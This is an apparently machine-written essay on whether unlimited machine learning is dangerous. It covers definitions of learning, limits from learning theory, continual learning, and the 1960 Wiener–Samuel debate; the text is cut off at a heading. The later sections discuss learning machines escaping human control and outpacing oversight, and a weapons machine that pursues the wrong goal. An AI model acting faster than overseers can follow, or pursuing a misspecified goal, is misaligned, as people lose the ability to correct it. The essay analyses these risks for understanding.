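# Unlimited learning in machines: whether it is dangerous, and how learning could be limited

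## What it means for a machine to learn without limit

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer program gets better at a task by working through data or experience, without a programmer writing a rule for every case. Spam filters, translation services and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude depend on it. The name dates to 1959, when *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, by the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel, described a program that learned to play checkers better than he could after 8 or 10 hours of machine time. Samuel gave the program the rules, a sense of what counted as progress toward winning, and an incomplete list of features of the board that might matter.

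Since 1960 people have argued that learning without a set limit makes a machine dangerous, whatever its makers built it for. The argument is hard to assess because researchers have never agreed on one meaning of "learning". "Unlimited" has at least five meanings, so a machine can be unlimited in one sense and almost rigid in another.

Samuel wanted machines to learn because programmers had to spell out every method in full, and a program that learned from experience would spare them much of that work. Simon (1983), in *Why Should Machines Learn?*, doubted that the effort was worthwhile. According to a reply from the same year, Scott's *Learning* (1983), Simon's point was that people learn slowly and tediously, whereas one program can pass its knowledge to any number of others by simple copying, so it might be better to program the knowledge in directly. Scott answered that experts often cannot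 state what they know. A chess grandmaster, for example, cannot supply an algorithm that reproduces his own play. Copying also spreads only knowledge that somebody or something has already acquired. Today's large models owe most of their abilities to training, which supports Scott's side of the argument.

### Three definitions of learning

Samuel wanted a computer to behave in a way that, in people or animals, "would be described as involving the process of learning". He gave no formal definition, so whether a machine learns depends on how observers ordinarily use the word. Simon, as quoted by Doyle (1988) in *On Rationality and Learning*, defined learning as adaptive changes in a system, after which it does the same task, or another from the same population of tasks, "more efficiently and more effectively the next time". Mitchell (1997), in the standard textbook *Machine Learning*, defined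 learning as improvement with experience at some task, and required the task T, the performance measure P and the experience E to be specified. For checkers, T is playing the game, P might be the share of games won, and E is the practice games.

Scott argued that Simon's definition was both too broad and too narrow. A man who puts a new blade in his razor shaves better the next time, but nobody would say that he or the razor had learned anything. Scott also told his readers that he was born on a Tuesday, which they learned even though it will almost certainly never help them do anything. He proposed instead that learning is "the organization of experience", meaning any process by which a system builds a record of its past dealings with the world that it can later retrieve and interpret.

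Mitchell's definition excludes the razor example, because experience did not cause the improvement. It does not resolve the Tuesday example, but that matters little for an inquiry into danger, because people fear what a learning machine becomes able to do. In Scott's more interesting example, a visitor happens to notice where a town's library is and a few minutes later is asked the way there. The information was useless when the visitor learned it, and nobody could have known then that it would become useful. The makers of a learning machine often cannot know this about the data they give it either.

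Mitchell's definition is also very wide. Riddle (1998), in lecture notes on the textbook, observed that it covers a database whose users update the entries, since the updates improve its answers to queries. Doyle would have objected to such breadth. He thought that memorising things, such as the shape of the 20,000th leaf one sees, is mostly a waste of resources, and that it counts as learning only when the memory is worth the resources it uses.

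A workable definition of learning is a lasting change in a system, caused by experience or data, that improves its later performance at some task. This takes the change in the system from Simon and the role of experience from Mitchell. The definition includes trivial learners, which seems right as long as nobody infers from the word "learning" that a system is clever or dangerous.

### A thermostat and a checkers program

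A plain thermostat switches the heating on when a room falls below a set temperature. It responds to its surroundings and keeps working acceptably as the weather changes, which is roughly how *Models of Learning Systems* (1978) defines an "adaptive" system. But it handles its thousandth cold evening exactly as it handled its first. *A General Theory of Intelligence* plots a system's problem-solving ability as a line over time, and the line is flat for a system that runs on instinct alone. The plain thermostat is not a learner under any of the three definitions. A thermostat that records when the house empties, and uses the record to warm the rooms before people come home, meets Simon's and Mitchell's definitions, and Samuel's onlooker would probably say it learns too.

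Samuel's checkers program is a clear case of learning that turns out to have an awkward side. The program looks a few moves ahead, gives each resulting position a score, and works backwards on the assumption that its opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for it. The score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a feature of the board, such as the difference in the number of pieces, and each w is a weight expressing how much that feature matters. Brooks writes in *Machine Learning Explained* that there are over thirty features.

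The program learned in two ways: by saving positions with their scores, which is called rote learning, and by adjusting the weights in the sum. If it looked three moves ahead and reached a saved position whose score had also come from looking three moves ahead, it got the benefit of a six-move search while searching only three. Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* separates systems that only become more efficient from systems whose knowledge changes. Rote learning is near the border between them, because the program could have worked out every saved score given enough time. But it had only about 30 seconds per move, so the saved scores improved its play.

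Scott recounts that as the program went on learning from poor players, it got better at beating them but worse at beating strong ones. By Simon's definition it both learned and failed to learn, because both kinds of game belong to the same population of tasks. Mitchell avoids this contradiction by insisting on a named measure, so the program improved on one measure and got worse on another. Whether a machine has "learned" therefore depends on what somebody chose to measure, and an improvement on that measure can hide a loss elsewhere.

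### Training, weights and freezing

The checkers program had a few dozen weights, each attached to a feature that Samuel had named. A modern neural network has billions of weights, and people chose the meaning of hardly any of them. The network is made of simple units called neurons, by loose analogy with the brain. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on its connections, adds up the products and passes on a result. The weights start out random, so the output is nonsense at first.

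Training a language model begins with prediction. The network receives a stretch of text and produces a probability for every word (in practice, every word or fragment of a word) that might come next. The training software compares these probabilities with the word that actually followed and computes the loss, a number that is large when the network gave the true word a low probability. Calculus then yields a slope for every weight: how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Each weight moves a small step in the opposite direction:

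new weight = old weight − step size × slope

With a weight of 0.50, a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. One such step barely improves the network's predictions, so developers repeat the procedure over an enormous amount of text. The network gradually learns to predict well, which requires it to pick up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Developers then adjust the weights further, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.

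Developers freeze a model before release, so the software uses the weights to compute answers but doesn't change them. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, described every leading model in public use as frozen in this way, so that a user who praises an answer doesn't alter the weights. Developers have good reasons for this. If every user's feedback changed the weights, malicious users could train the model to be racist. Well-meaning users would do damage too, because new learning in a neural network tends to overwrite old learning, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

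A frozen model can still pick things up inside a conversation. If a user explains the rules of an invented card game, the model may play it tolerably a few lines later, even though its weights have not changed. The explanation sits in the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time, and the fixed weights process it along with everything else there. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated this ability in 2020. Context windows have since become very large (Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about 2 million fragments of text, or some 25 novels), but anything added during a conversation is lost when the conversation ends, unless something saves it.

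With stored memory, the software around the model writes notes to a separate database and puts the relevant ones back into the context window later. Transformer compares such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. A person can read the notes, and deleting them all restores the model to what it was on the day of release. Learning in weights, by contrast, spreads each change over a great many numbers, none of which has a plain meaning.

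Some designs fall in between, so it matters which part of a system is frozen. Developers can freeze the main network and train a small set of added weights. Google's Titans design also keeps the core frozen, but it adds a small memory module that updates its own weights while the system is running, whenever it receives surprising input.

### Notes and rewritten code

Whether a frozen model that reads its own notes is learning depends on the definition of learning. Transformer takes learning to be, at its core, the updating of weights, and by that definition the model does not learn. On Simon's and Mitchell's definitions, the answer depends on whether the notes count as part of the system. If they do, and a note about Monday's failure prevents the same failure on Tuesday, then the system has improved with experience even though the model itself has not changed.

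The wider boundary is better for questions of danger because the whole assembly acts on the world. Using it means accepting the awkward case of Riddle's database, and counting a model that has stored a customer's address as having learned a little. A note that misleads the model changes it but isn't learning, because learning requires performance to improve. An explanation that disappears with the conversation doesn't count either, because nothing lasting has changed. Learning that continues while a system is in use, whether through its weights or through stored notes, tools or instructions, is called continual learning.

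The definitions differ in another way when applied to a system that rewrites its own code. If the system tries a new search routine on a set of test problems and keeps it because the scores went up, that is learning under any of the definitions. If it switches to a faster routine after proving that the old and new ones always give the same answers, Simon would count this as learning, since the system does its task more efficiently. Mitchell's definition fits less well, because the change did not come from experience. A rewrite that makes the system worse is self-modification without learning. Self-modification and learning overlap, but an argument about one does not automatically apply to the other.

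Self-rewriting also calls into question an assumption that earlier writers could make without much thought, that an agent's architecture is fixed. In Doyle's account, this fixed architecture defines the agent's possible states and the changes through which it learns. If a system can edit its architecture, it can alter which changes are possible, and it is then unclear what, if anything, remains fixed.

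### Five things that "unlimited" can mean

Unlimited learning in a machine can only mean learning that nobody has set a limit on, because no machine has infinite memory or speed. Such a limit could have been set in several places.

**No ceiling on what the learner can represent.** Samuel's weighted sum can express that a feature is good or bad for the program, but it cannot express that two features matter only when they occur together, however much the program practises. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel replaced the sum with signature tables, which he judged much superior, although the program still could not outplay the masters. Theorists call the set of rules that a learner can express its hypothesis class, and the richness of that set its statistical capacity.

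A program that learns to name colours has no such ceiling if it stores every labelled sample and gives each new colour the name of the nearest stored sample. More samples allow finer boundaries between colours, and the design sets no limit on this refinement, but the program will learn only the names of colours.

Learning without limit can mean learning with no restriction of subject. Samuel saw two routes to machine learning. One was a randomly connected network, trained by reward and punishment, which should lead in time to general-purpose learning machines. The other was an organised system that could learn only certain things and needed reprogramming for each new application. He chose the specialised route because it was the one that worked in 1959. Large language models belong to the general-purpose line. Their training text covers medicine, law, cookery and almost everything else people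 write about. However, even a model trained this broadly takes nothing further into its weights, on any subject, once its developers freeze it.

Machine learning can be unlimited in time. Brooks describes a learner that nobody ever has to stop, a machine called MENACE that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes in 1960 and that learned noughts and crosses. Michie, a wartime codebreaker who had moved to the University of Edinburgh, had no computer available. MENACE has 304 boxes, one for each essentially different position in which it has to choose a move, and the beads in each box stand for the possible moves. An operator draws a bead at random and makes that move. After a loss, the operator removes the beads drawn during the game. After a draw, the operator returns each bead to its box with one more of the same colour, and after a win, with three more.

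MENACE can keep learning for as long as somebody is willing to play, but it has little to achieve. In Brooks's simulations, it drew every game after about 200 games of practice against a perfect opponent, and a draw is the best possible result against perfect play. Everything it learns is stored in 1,087 bead counts. It has no concept of three in a row, so what it learns about a diagonal in one position doesn't change the bead counts for a different position. This kind of endless learning falls far short of what researchers call open-endedness, which requires a system to keep producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from.

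Learning without limit can mean learning with no limit on speed. Michie played 220 games against MENACE by hand. Brooks ran it as a computer program, repeatedly playing 4,000 games at a time against three different simulated opponents. Only the processor determines how fast the program learns. With a faster computer, it would reach the end of what it can learn sooner, but it would still have only 1,087 numbers and one game to learn.

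**No part of the learner is exempt from change.** Samuel's checkers program could adjust many of its weights, but he didn't let it change the sign of the term for piece advantage, which made it good to have more pieces than the opponent. He noted that with the sign reversed, the program would play give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning would only make it better at that. He regarded the sign as part of the instructions that defined the task. A learner with no exempt part could change even those instructions. Such a learner need not be powerful. It could be a short program that runs for an hour on an old laptop with no network connection, has only lists of names to sort, and is allowed to rewrite all of its own code, including the lines that decide which rewrites to keep.

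Warnings about unlimited learning usually concern a machine that lacks several of these limits at once. That may well be the case to worry about, but an argument for it has to address the combination, because we can infer very little about the other limits from evidence that a system lacks one.

### Two claims to keep apart

The old argument contains two claims, and people who make it tend to slide from one to the other:

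- Unlimited learning leads to danger.
- Learning is itself the source of that danger.

To support the claim that unlimited learning leads to danger, one has to say which limits are missing and show how their absence leads to harm. MENACE, for example, can keep learning indefinitely without endangering anyone. Under this claim, the harm could come about in any way, including through bad instructions, careless owners or sheer ability.

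Calling learning the source of the danger goes further, because it implies that removing the learning and leaving everything else unchanged should remove the danger. Simon's point about copying suggests a way to check this, which is to copy a learning system at some moment and freeze the copy. The copy has the same competence as the original, meaning it can do the same things now, but it will learn nothing more. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) treats learning and competence as separable in practice as well as in principle. If the frozen copy is just as dangerous as the original, then the source of the danger is what the system can do, and learning was how the danger came about.

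Samuel's program illustrates both possibilities on a harmless scale. With the sign reversed, every hour of learning takes the program further from what its owner presumably wanted, but the fault lies in an instruction that a person wrote. Once the sign is corrected, the same learning procedure is desirable again. The program's decline against strong players had a different cause. Nobody had given it a wrong aim. It deteriorated because it kept learning from whatever opponents it happened to meet, and freezing it beforehand would have preserved its play. In this case the learning itself did the damage, even though the program was tightly limited in subject and in what it could represent.

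The effect of limiting learning depends on what makes a system dangerous. If the harm comes from continued learning, freezing the system removes it, and even modest learners may need monitoring. If the harm comes from competence, a limit on learning helps only by keeping competence low, and it comes too late once the system has the dangerous ability.

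## What bounds any learner

Some limits on learning apply to every machine, whatever its makers decide. If one of them kept machines below human ability, unlimited learning would be much less worrying than its critics suppose. These limits come from logic, statistics, the theory of computation and scarce resources, and most rule out less than their names suggest.

### No learner suits every problem

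In a puzzle from Nautilus' *The Fundamental Limits of Machine Learning* (2016), 1 and 4 make 5, 2 and 5 make 12, and 3 and 6 make 21. The solver must work out what 8 and 11 make. One rule multiplies the first number by one more than the second, which gives 96. Another adds both numbers to the previous answer, which gives 40. Both rules fit all three examples, so anyone who prefers one of them is relying on something other than the data.

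The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, generalises the point. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with oatmeal that is either tasty or not on each of three mornings, which gives eight possible histories. A learning algorithm predicts each morning's result from the record so far, and each prediction is wrong in half of the histories still possible. The algorithm therefore makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories and three mistakes in one history. The same count holds for all 128 possible algorithms, including one that always predicts the opposite of what has happened before. If the histories are equally likely, every algorithm is right half the time on average.

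Cross-validation is the standard practice of testing several methods on held-back data and choosing the one that does best. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert points out that choosing the method that did worst would work equally well on average over all possible problems.

The theorem rules out a learner that succeeds on every conceivable problem without assuming anything, but it allows one that succeeds on all the problems our world contains. Treating the eight histories as equally likely assumes that the past carries no information about the future, or, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald put it, that learning is impossible. Wolpert doesn't recommend that assumption, but he correctly adds that it isn't enough to observe that the real world is more orderly, because the learner's preferences have to match that order.

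In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) offer evidence of such a match. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Almost all strings have no description much shorter than themselves, and at most about one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits, but the labels in real datasets compressed well. They also rearranged tables of advertising clicks and airline delays into images and fed them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still fitted the correct labels more readily than random labels. GPT-3 strongly favoured number sequences that a short rule could generate, and so did language models whose weights were still random. People tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern, so these datasets may make the world look somewhat more regular than it is. The results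 are still good evidence that one general-purpose learner can cover a very wide range of the subjects people care about.

### How much data a learner needs

Learning theorists get around the no-free-lunch theorem by restricting the hypothesis class, the set of rules open to the learner. The standard framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) uses a version in which the learner receives independent random examples from an unknown distribution, each labeled by the same unknown rule in the class. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule it returns mislabels at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same distribution. A class is PAC learnable if, for every ε and δ above zero, a single finite number of examples is enough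 for every distribution and every true rule in the class.

Suppose a thermostat has to learn the outdoor temperature at which a household stops using its heating. It sees some randomly chosen days and sets its threshold at the temperature of the coldest day on which the heating was off. It can then be wrong only on days with temperatures between the true threshold and the one it set. If such days make up more than 5% of the total, every sampled day must have missed the 5% of days that lie just above the true threshold. One sampled day misses that band with probability 0.95, and m sampled days all miss it with probability 0.95 to the power m, which drops below 0.05 at m = 59. So in any climate, 59 days are enough to give 95% confidence that the thermostat will be wrong on at most 5% of days.

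Learning a rule from a richer class takes more examples, and the VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) measures how many more. A class "shatters" a set of points if it contains a rule for every way of labelling the points yes or no. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

- **Thresholds** have VC dimension 1. A threshold can put a single day on either side. With two days, no threshold can label the colder one "heating off" and the warmer one "heating on".
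- **Straight lines in the plane** have VC dimension 3. Three points at the corners of a triangle have eight labellings, and a line can produce each of them by cutting off one corner or none. Four points defeat it. If one lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from them. If the four form the corners of a square, no line puts one diagonal pair on one side and the other pair on the other.

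A rule's VC dimension need not match its number of adjustable parts. A rule that labels numbers by whether a sine wave is above or below zero has one adjustable part, the wave's frequency. Its VC dimension is still infinite, because for any number of suitably chosen points, each possible labelling can be fitted by some frequency.

A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. Hanneke settled a long-standing question by proving that, up to a constant factor, the number of examples required is

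(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

The number of examples required thus grows in proportion to d. One of the lower bounds he cites is (d − 1)/(32ε), for small ε and δ. At an error of 1%, this is about three examples per unit of dimension, so learning a class with a VC dimension of a million takes more than three million examples in the worst case.

These results rule out a learner that can express anything and still guarantee success from a fixed number of examples. They don't prevent such a learner from doing well in a friendly case. The colour-naming program that stores every labelled sample has infinite VC dimension, and it works because neighbouring shades usually have the same name. (One theorem about self-modifying systems also turns on finite VC dimension; it belongs with capacity caps.)

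The guarantees also depend on conditions that many real learners don't meet. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) lists several, including that the examples are independent and that their distribution doesn't change. It gives drug discovery as a field where the examples aren't independent, because chemists pick by hand the compounds they test. A machine that acts on the world changes what it will see next, which breaks both conditions. The theory therefore offers less reassurance about a system that learns for years while in use than about the thermostat.

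### Why very large networks generalise

Neural networks with billions of weights, trained on true labels, usually do well on examples they have never seen. Worst-case theory does not explain this success. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) note in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* that deep networks can fit their training data almost perfectly even when the labels are random. A network that can fit every labelling of its training set shatters that set, so its VC dimension is at least the number of training examples, which makes the worst-case guarantee worthless.

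The worst-case bound takes in every rule the network could express, however contorted. Training doesn't land on all of these rules equally often, and the rules it does find tend to be simple. Goldblum and colleagues use a bound that gives credit for simplicity. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of examples and K is the length, in bits, of the shortest self-contained description of the trained network. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula. For example, a network might have a million 32-bit weights and be trained on a million examples, with δ = 0.01. If nothing shorter than the full list of weights describes it, K is 32 million and the added term is about 3.3, which makes the bound useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If the trained network compresses to 10,000 bits, the added term is about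 0.06, so the error on new examples will be at most six percentage points above the training error.

Bounds of this kind accounted for most of the measured performance of the networks that handled photographs and tables of clicks and delays. They show that a trained network which compresses well will generalise, but they only partly explain why ordinary training finds such networks so reliably. Large language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text, and Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues think the role of memorisation in learning is not fully understood. Some memorisation is surely necessary, since nobody can derive an irregular verb from a pattern. The main lesson for the question of limits is that exceeding a worst-case bound is no evidence that a large network will fail.

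### What no program can compute

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor. It considers every program that would print the data seen so far, gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and predicts what comes next by a weighted vote. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) counts Solomonoff among the founders of the field that formalized Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Given enough data, the predictor learns to predict any sequence that a program can generate.

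No program can be this predictor. If one were, somebody could write a second program that runs the predictor at every step and prints whichever bit it rated less likely. The predictor should learn the resulting sequence, because a program generates it, but it would rate the wrong bit more likely every time. This argument rules out perfect general prediction for brains as much as for computers. A program can still approximate the predictor, for instance by considering only short programs and stopping each after a fixed time, and the proof does not imply that such approximations must be poor.

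Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017) found a stranger obstacle in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*, better known in its 2019 version, *Learnability Can Be Undecidable*. Their learner sees random draws from an unknown distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1. It must name a finite set of numbers that captures nearly as much of the probability as any finite set could. They reduced this task to a game for two cooperating players, Alice and Bob. Alice receives a finite set of numbers and passes a few of them to Bob, who must reply with a finite set containing everything she received.

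With whole numbers the game is easy, because Alice can send the largest and Bob can reply with every whole number up to it. With the numbers between 0 and 1, the players can succeed with messages of bounded size only if finitely many sizes of infinity lie between the whole numbers and the continuum. The usual axioms of mathematics, known as ZFC, neither prove nor refute that, so they can't settle whether the task is learnable.

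The researchers conceded that this case may not arise in practice. A follow-up, *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026), shows that the phenomenon occurs even in a class of VC dimension two. The learner receives only positive examples, must output a rule from the class, and may not use random numbers. With random numbers, it provably succeeds. The problem also disappears whenever the set of possible examples is countable, meaning its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every file a computer can store is a finite string of bits, and such strings are countable, so this result does not limit any actual machine.

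"Undecidable" can also mean that no program can answer the question for every input in finite time, a meaning that Taylor (2019) distinguishes from the first in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) proves that learnability can be undecidable in this sense too, for ordinary yes-or-no classification among other settings. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022) extends the result to a broad range of computer-describable families of classes. This limit applies to real computers, and it rules out a general test that could read the description of any hypothesis class and correctly report whether the class is learnable. People can still settle particular cases, such as thresholds and lines, and the lack of a general test does not make the learner weaker.

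### Data, experiments and energy

A shortage of data limits today's systems far more than logic does. According to the forum essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, leading models have already taken in essentially the entire public internet. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process), and projected that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. A learner that depends on what people have already written has therefore reached its limit, or nearly. The limit doesn't apply in the same way where a computer can check the results, because a program can generate its own games of checkers or attempted proofs and learn from which ones succeed.

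Physical experiments are harder to run in large numbers. The thermostat needed 59 independent examples. If each example is a wheat harvest, collecting them one after another takes 59 years. Planting 59 plots in one summer is quicker, but they all share the same weather, so the examples are no longer independent and the guarantee no longer holds. A cleverer learner can choose more informative experiments, run many at once and simulate some of them, but it cannot find out what a drug does over five years in less than five years unless some earlier sign predicts the outcome. *Limits of and to (artificial) Intelligence*, an informal essay sceptical of superintelligence, adds that cost and ethics restrict which experiments anyone may attempt. These limits slow learning about things that are slow or expensive to test, but have little effect on learning in mathematics or software.

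Energy limits training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If a data centre performs 500 billion operations per joule, a plausible round figure for recent chips under realistic load, a training run of 10²⁶ operations uses about 56 gigawatt-hours. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts and uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years, some 16,000 times less. Human-level learning is therefore physically possible with a tiny fraction of the energy developers now use, although they train a model only once and can then copy it freely.

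### Forgetting, lost plasticity and collapse

Three further obstacles apply to learning that continues for a long time. The oldest is catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen, in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, taught a small network to add one to single digits and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it lost the first. The same weights hold both skills, and a training step adjusts them to suit the old skill only if it includes old examples. Developers avoid the problem in ordinary training by shuffling all the material together.

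*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a recent attempt to prevent forgetting while a system is in use. Hope, a successor to Google's Titans design, contains blocks of weights that update at different speeds. New material goes first into the fast blocks and can settle gradually into slower ones. In one test, models had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang. Ordinary models that relied on the context window lost much of the first language when the second was added. A model with three levels of update speed did nearly as well as it had with one language alone. The largest model built entirely on the Hope design had 1.3 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Forgetting is still a reason to freeze models in 2026, but the trend of the research doesn't suggest that the problem is permanent.

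A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare (2023) turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of tasks. Each task required a network to tell two kinds of image apart. The network's accuracy was 89% on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear network's. This loss is different from forgetting because accuracy was measured on each new task, not on old ones. It appeared across many network designs and training methods.

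Keeping the weights small and adding slight random changes to them considerably reduced the network's loss of learning ability. A method called continual backpropagation, which resets a small fraction of the least-used neurons after each example, appeared to keep the network learning indefinitely. These networks were much smaller than today's leading models, so the experiment doesn't establish that the method works at that scale. But it is evidence against the idea that neural networks must become less able to learn as training continues.

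Model collapse affects a system that trains on its own output. Suppose a word makes up one in every thousand words of human text, and a model learns its word frequencies from a sample of 1,000 words. There is a 37% chance that the sample doesn't contain the word. In that case, the model gives the word a probability of zero and never writes it, so a successor trained only on that model's text cannot recover it. Rare words tend to disappear first, and more words are lost with each generation.

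Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, observed this in a language model of 125 million weights. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text from the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits. When they kept a tenth of the original data in every round, the damage was minor. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, added the generated text to all the earlier data, and the error stopped growing.

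Because of model collapse, a system cannot keep learning by training only on its own unchecked writing. A system that also trains on human text, or that discards generated proofs that fail a check, gets information from outside its own output. Developers in 2026 train on a good deal of machine-generated material with these precautions, so for them avoiding collapse is mainly a matter of handling data carefully.

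### Where the ceiling lies

The bounds of logic, statistics and computation apply to people too. The brain, as Nautilus observes, was tuned by evolution to certain patterns, and it does badly with others, such as stock market movements. No brain computes Solomonoff's predictions. Since people reached human ability under these bounds, the bounds must allow at least that much. A ceiling exactly at human ability would be a remarkable coincidence, because the mathematics doesn't refer to humans. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, experts with doctorates in the field score around 70% and frontier models above 90%. This is only one written exam, but the scores show no sign of a barrier at the human level.

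*Limits of and to (artificial) Intelligence* questions whether more computing power would make a machine far more capable than many people working together with computers. The doubt is fair, and the essay is right that a system can keep improving forever without passing a certain limit. But this is reassuring only if the limit is low enough, and the essay offers no evidence of where it is. The practical bounds don't show this either. They can delay a learner for years, especially where it needs slow experiments, and research may produce less for the same effort as it goes on. But people also learned from scarce data, slow experiments and very little energy. These bounds rule out a literally unlimited learner, but none of them sets the limit at or below human ability.

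## The argument that learning machines outrun human understanding

None of those bounds stops a machine from learning things its makers do not know. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought that checkers programs had already done so by 1960. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued in the journal *Science* that such machines could be dangerous even if people would understand them eventually. His argument has four steps:

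- Learning machines go beyond what their designers put into them.
- They act faster than people can understand what they are doing.
- People's criticism therefore comes too late to change the action.
- So a machine with the wrong purpose does its harm before anyone can intervene.

### Wiener's case for each step

Wiener rejected the common opinion that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that people can therefore always interfere. A game-playing machine with fixed weights keeps losing to the same trick, but a learning machine adjusts its weights to fit the record of past games. Wiener reported that IBM's checkers machines could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. In his view, they "escape from the completely effective control" of their maker by learning in this way. He saw no definite limit to how many further levels of revision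 engineers could add, such as one that judges how much of the old record is still relevant. With each level, the designer understands less of how the machine reaches its conclusions.

Wiener conceded that people may be unable to build a machine whose behaviour they could never understand. But understanding it may take years, and the machine may finish its task long before then, just as a car may hit a wall before the driver has reacted. An off switch doesn't solve this, because an operator who doesn't know what the machine is doing doesn't know when to switch it off. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who cannot stand because his muscles, though they work, send back no information about his position.

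Wiener illustrated the danger of giving a machine the wrong purpose with stories about magic that grants wishes literally. In one, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. In Wiener's industrial example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt with unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His most serious example is a learning machine that controls weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to teach it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation.

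Wiener named the difference between the time scales of machines and humans as one of the chief causes of danger. He thought this difference causes trouble whichever of the two is faster. He applied the same point to science, which develops so slowly that a scientist sees only a small part of what his own work leads to.

The examples support different steps of the argument, and only the imagined weapons machine combines them all. Samuel's checkers program made every move slowly and in plain sight, so it is not an example of a machine too fast to follow. Samuel also kept control of it even when it won, since he could switch it off at any time. The bottle factory doesn't learn, and six months is slow enough that an owner who counted his stock every month would have noticed the problem. Wiener established only that if a machine has the wrong purpose and does irreversible harm faster than people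 can understand it, they cannot correct it in time. Learning contributes to this because it keeps the designer from knowing how the machine will pursue its purpose.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel, who had written the kind of program that Wiener cited, answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960. A photograph with the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) shows him playing his program on an IBM 7090 in 1959.

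Arthur L. Samuel wrote that "a machine is not a genie", in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. He claimed that anyone who thinks otherwise believes either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

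Whether this refutes Wiener's claim about originality depends on what "put in" means. Samuel's rules, his list of features and the practice games caused the program's final weights, so in a causal sense everything was put in. But Samuel could not have written those weights down beforehand. Similarly, a person who programs a computer to find prime numbers has settled what the billionth one will be without knowing what it is. Wiener's argument requires only that the programmer cannot foresee the result, and Samuel more or less concedes this with the phrase "subsidiary intentions".

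Samuel's objection that machines have no will does count against one passage in Wiener, which compares intelligent machines to a clever Greek slave who comes to dominate his Roman master. A slave has aims of his own, and Samuel was right that the checkers program had none. The rest of Wiener's case doesn't depend on the comparison, because the bottle factory in his example ruins its owner without having any aims of its own.

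Neither point bears on speed. In his comments on an older paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) even said that the computer was a million times as fast as the brain. The reply also strengthens Wiener's warning about wrong purposes. If a machine returns only what its programmer put in, it also returns the programmer's mistakes, as Samuel knew when he fixed the sign of the term for piece advantage.

By 1981 Samuel considered Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and complained that people who shared them blamed the computer for human failings. Wiener had come close to agreeing that the fault lay with people when he described the danger as "essentially intellectual laziness" in an interview, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*. They differed on how likely people are to be lazy. Two decades without disaster are only weak evidence on that, because few computers of the time learned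 anything and even fewer acted without a person in between.

### A definition of open-endedness

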